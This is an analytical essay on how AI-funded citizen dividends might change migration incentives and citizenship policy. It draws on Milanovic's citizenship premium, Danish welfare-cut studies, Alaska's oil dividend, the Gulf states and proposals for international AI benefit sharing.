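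The economist Branko Milanovic uses the term *citizenship premium* for the part of a person's income explained by the country they belong to. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, he notes that 97 percent of people remain in the country where they were born, so for most people the premium or penalty is set at birth.

In *Global Inequality of Opportunity*, Milanovic used household surveys from around 2008, covering 94 percent of the world's population, to divide each country's people into 100 groups by income. Differences between countries accounted for almost three-quarters of the variation in income among all these groups when every country counted equally, and about two-thirds when larger countries counted for more.

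Milanovic also reports each country's average income premium over the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country in the data. The premium is 355 percent for the United States, 329 percent for Sweden, 164 percent for Brazil and 32 percent for Yemen. These figures are far too low if read as ordinary percentages. The same calculation implies a typical Congolese income of about $185 a year, and 355 percent more than that is only about $840, while even the poorest one percent of Germans had about $2,200. The calculation uses logarithms of income, and the error probably arose in converting the results to percentages. The ranking of countries is still useful.

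These estimates are based on where people live, not their citizenship, so they combine what a foreigner could earn in a country with what only its citizens receive. AI could lower the first and raise the second. Suppose people earn $50,000 a year in a rich country and $2,000 in a poor one. AI then lowers the rich country's wages to $10,000, and its government pays each citizen $60,000 a year from taxes on AI companies. Someone from the poor country would now gain $8,000 a year by moving on a work visa, instead of $48,000, but would gain $68,000 a year if they also got citizenship.

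Several plans for sharing AI income would create a gap of this kind. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that large companies give shares to a public fund, which would make yearly payments to all American citizens. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that OpenAI has since proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans a stake in AI companies.

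Milanovic considers an extreme case in which income depends entirely on a person's country of birth. Working harder at home would then bring no reward, and migration would be the only way to become richer. If a country's economy ran on AI and only its citizens received the income, everyone born elsewhere would be close to this situation.

### What a newcomer costs the people already there

Suppose a country of 10 million people receives $200 billion a year from AI and divides it equally, so each resident gets $20,000. A newcomer who adds nothing to output gets an equal share, all of which comes out of the other residents' payments. One such newcomer lowers each payment by a fifth of a cent, but a million would lower it to about $18,200.

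In a wage economy, the newcomer produces most of what she receives. If she adds $47,000 to output and gets $50,000 in take-home pay and public services, she costs the other residents $3,000 a year. A million people like her would cost each existing resident about $300. If she added $52,000 instead, the others would gain. Voters in a wage economy can therefore argue about which migrants add more than they receive, and employers who need workers will argue for letting them in. In the dividend economy, a newcomer's skills don't change the result, and employers have no reason to argue for admitting her.

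Fast growth would make the loss easier to bear. If the fund grew by 20 percent a year, the payment would return to $20,000 about six months after a million people arrived. Very rich voters might accept the loss out of generosity, or to bring in relatives. But they would still receive about 9 percent less each year than if they had kept the newcomers out.

A country could also admit people without giving them transfers, at least at first. That removes the direct cost to residents, but if there are few jobs, it also removes much of the reason to come.

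### Whether payments attract migrants

Denmark has changed its benefits for immigrants sharply enough for researchers to measure the effect. In July 2002 it cut welfare payments by up to half for new immigrants from outside the EU, who had to live in Denmark for seven years before getting the full rate. It reversed the cut in 2012 and brought it back in 2015, when the government advertised the lower rates in Lebanese newspapers.

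Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2019), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, compared immigration from outside the EU with immigration from inside it, which the cuts did not affect. Adjusted for their different trends, the two moved together for twenty years before the first cut, diverged after it, converged when Denmark restored the benefits, and diverged again in 2015. At full effect, the cut reduced net migration from outside the EU by about 5,000 people a year, or 3.7 percent of the non-EU immigrants living in Denmark before the reform. The whole reduction came from asylum seekers and family migrants. The cuts did not cover people who came to work or study, and their number stayed the same.

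In a comment with the same title, Adema (2026) argues that this estimate is much too large. The original study measured net migration by the yearly change in the number of immigrants aged 30 or over, which also rises when an immigrant already in Denmark turns 30. Many young people had arrived in the 1990s, so this method exaggerated both the earlier upward trend and the later fall. When Adema counted actual arrivals and departures, the average shortfall from 2002 to 2011 was 1,900 people a year instead of 3,900. Denmark had also received unusually many Iraqis and Afghans, whose arrivals fell across the Nordic countries after 2001.

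The published version of the original study gives an elasticity of 1.3, which means that halving benefits would reduce net migration by about 59 percent. Adema estimates an elasticity of at most 0.28 for arrivals, which implies a fall of at most about 18 percent, and cannot rule out no effect. The estimated elasticity for asylum applications is higher, at 0.77, but very uncertain. Even these figures may be too high, because Denmark tightened its asylum and family rules at the same time. Adema also finds no sign that Denmark became more popular when it restored the benefits in 2012.

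Both studies concern where migrants go, not whether they leave home. Agersnap and colleagues note that Danish benefits are unlikely to make an Afghan emigrate but may lead one who is already leaving to choose Denmark over Sweden or Germany. Each country therefore has a reason to offer newcomers less than its neighbours do. Countries that paid AI dividends might compete in the same way to be the least generous to foreigners.

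Alaska pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Americans can move there freely, and they qualify after living there for one calendar year, according to the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Alaska Migration Data*. But Brooks reports in *Alaska population rises slightly, but more people continue to move out* that 1,740 more people left than arrived between 2024 and 2025, the thirteenth consecutive year of net losses. The losses might have been larger without the dividend, so it may still attract some people.

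In *Cash Transfers and Migration*, James and Watson (2024) conclude from a survey experiment that payments by American states would probably attract new residents, though respondents did not have to move. Alaska's dividend may also help people leave poor places, as cash transfers have done in several developing countries. In an undergraduate thesis, Kurland (2017) found that larger dividends were associated with more moves from remote parts of Alaska to cities such as Anchorage.

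These payments are too small to be good evidence of how a $20,000 dividend would affect migration. A $1,500 cheque adds little to an American income and may not make up for Alaska's winters, but $20,000 is ten times the income of someone living on $2,000 a year. The income gap was closer to that size in Puerto Rico in the 1950s, when mainland incomes were about five times those on the island and about a fifth of the population left. But Puerto Ricans were moving to jobs, and no country has offered a large payment to anyone who arrives from a much poorer country.

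A dividend could attract some people less than wages do now. A builder who could earn $50,000 abroad today would get only a $20,000 dividend if his work were no longer needed. The dividend would matter most to people who now gain little from moving, such as parents with many children or those too old or ill to work. The number who got in would depend on border enforcement, which AI may make cheaper.

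### The Gulf states

The nearest existing model is the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Much of their income comes from oil and gas, which, like highly automated AI companies, can produce great wealth with few workers. The Migration Policy Institute's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot* describes how rulers secured citizens' loyalty by giving them a share of this wealth through government jobs, services and subsidies. The rulers then made citizenship harder to get, to preserve its value as millions of foreigners arrived.

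Kuwaiti citizens receive health care, education, public-sector jobs, subsidised housing, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National (2025). Foreigners mostly cannot claim these benefits. They made up 68 percent of Kuwait's population in 2024, 53 percent of Bahrain's and 44 percent of Saudi Arabia's, according to *GCC*, a table from GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration.

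Under the *kafala* system, a foreign worker needs a local sponsor, usually the employer, to live in the country. Sponsors have often held workers' passports and been able to stop them from changing jobs, which keeps pay low. In 2012 Saudi men earned two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same type of job. Several Gulf states have since made it easier to change employers, but the Migration Policy Institute finds that the reforms mainly help skilled workers. Rich or exceptionally qualified foreigners can now get long-term residence, and a few can become citizens. Saudi Arabia sells permanent residence for about $213,000.

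By February 2026, Kuwait had also stripped at least 50,000 existing citizens of their nationality, equivalent to about 3 percent of its citizens in 2024 (Sergie, 2026, *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown*). The government says they obtained citizenship illegitimately, and its interior minister said a new law was needed to prevent abuse of the welfare benefits that come with it. Subsidies and salaries take up 80 percent of the state budget, which has often been in deficit. In June, Kuwait revoked the citizenship of another 2,192 people (The National, 2026, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown*). Saving money may not be the only motive, since rights groups say the government has also targeted political opponents. But the case suggests that when citizenship brings valuable payments, a government short of money may try to exclude some citizens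 as well as foreigners.

Unlike an automated economy, the Gulf still needs foreign workers. The Oman Observer's *GCC workforce reaches 31.8 million* (2026) counts only 5.6 million employed citizens. Construction employs about 20 percent of the region's workforce and private households 17 percent, according to Muscat Daily. Gulf governments therefore admit foreigners but deny them citizenship, and many of these workers earn enough to send money home. If robots could build towers and clean houses, the same governments could protect citizens' benefits without admitting foreign workers.

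Some jobs might survive because people prefer a human to do them. Citizens with large dividends could pay well for a nanny, a nurse or a cook, and might want the government to admit foreigners for this work. Those jobs would probably be too few to support migration on the Gulf's present scale.

### Whether countries admit more people when they give them fewer rights

Ruhs (2011), in *Openness, Skills and Rights*, argues that the Gulf is an extreme case of a wider pattern. Giving low-paid migrant workers some rights, above all access to welfare, costs the destination country money, so a government may admit more of these workers if it can withhold those rights.

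Ruhs scored 104 labour immigration programmes in 46 countries in 2009 on how easily they admitted workers and what rights they gave them. Programmes for skilled workers were more open and gave more rights. But among programmes for workers of similar skill in the richest countries, Ruhs found "some evidence" that the more open ones restricted certain rights more. Governments of sending countries seem to recognise this trade-off. In the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Price of Rights*, Ruhs says that few of them insist on equal rights for their citizens abroad because they fear losing access to jobs there.

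Cummins and Rodriguez (2009), in *Is There a Numbers versus Rights Trade-off in Immigration Policy?*, compared countries' migrant populations with three measures of migrants' rights and found no consistent pattern. Two of the measures had almost no correlation with the number of migrants, and the third had a moderate negative one across only 20 countries. When the Gulf states were excluded, developed countries had more migrants than other countries and gave them more rights. Cummins and Rodriguez doubt that the Gulf's experience applies to democracies, because an authoritarian government might deny migrants rights regardless of how many it admitted.

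The two studies measure slightly different things. A country's migrant population includes refugees, relatives and people who came decades ago, while Ruhs looked at the rules for admitting new workers. A country could have many migrants with full rights and still refuse to admit more cleaners on those terms. Free movement in the EU is harder to reconcile with Ruhs's findings, and his index leaves it out. Member states admit each other's citizens without limit and give them nearly all the rights their own citizens have. But they agreed to this as part of a much larger bargain, mostly with countries that were not much poorer.

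An AI dividend would be an unusually expensive right, so Ruhs's argument implies that countries would be more willing to admit immigrants who did not receive it. That may hold while countries still need workers. Once they do not, withholding the dividend would reduce the cost of admitting immigrants but give residents no reason to want them. Democracies would also find it hard to withhold the dividend permanently, because immigrants who can become citizens will eventually get both the dividend and a vote. Residents who wanted to protect their payments might make citizenship harder to get, as the Gulf rulers did, or admit fewer people.

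### Sharing AI income across borders

When new technology makes some people in a country richer and others poorer, the government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* points out that this does not work when a whole country loses, because its government cannot tax winners who live abroad.

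*The Windfall Clause* proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. The promise costs them little now, since most will never make such profits. Yelizarova doubts that this would work, because a company can shift, hide or reinvest its profits to stay below the level that triggers the donation. She also considers public ownership of shares in AI companies, charges on firms that automate jobs, and national taxes paid into an international fund. The fund would pay individuals directly, starting with the poorest communities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, has explored a similar fund in which everyone born on earth would hold a share.

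The effect of such payments on the motive to move depends on who gets them. Suppose a global fund pays everyone $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $8 trillion a year. Someone in a poor country now has $3,000 instead of $2,000, and a person living on the dividend in the rich country has $21,000 instead of $20,000. The difference is still $18,000, so the odds of moving do not change in the dollar version of the choice model. In the ratio version (with *e* at 1), they fall by 30 percent.

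Money that goes only to poor countries would reduce migration more. If the United States paid its roughly 340 million people $20,000 each and sent a tenth of the total abroad, that tenth would come to $680 billion a year, about as much as migrants sent to all low- and middle-income countries in 2024. It would give each of the 700 million people in low-income countries about $970. For a person with an income of $2,000 a year, the odds of moving would fall by 39 percent in the ratio version and 16 percent in the dollar version (with α at 0.060). But the models leave out people who want to move and cannot afford the fare. A few years of payments could cover their journey, so migration from the poorest places might rise at first.

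Cash would also leave people with other reasons to migrate. The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Fifty-seven percent chose free public services, and only 10 percent chose direct cash. A family that receives an extra $970 per person may still want to move if the nearest hospital has no doctor or the police are dangerous. Sharing AI itself could help with some services. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* discusses giving other countries the resources to develop and use AI, and sharing defensive tools such as systems that detect pandemics.

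A dividend that people could collect anywhere might lead some of them to move from rich countries to cheaper ones. An American with $20,000 a year and no job to stay for could live much better where rent and food are cheap. If everyone in the world received the payment, nobody would have to cross a border to get it.

Public support for sharing on this scale is uncertain. In the same survey, 64 percent said a global AI fund should start with the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty. But the survey was online, two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and Americans were not asked to give up part of their own dividend. The plans proposed by Altman and OpenAI would pay only Americans.

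Governments might still send money abroad in return for help with border control, as the EU did with Turkey in 2016. A leading country would have less reason to do so if AI made its borders cheap to guard.
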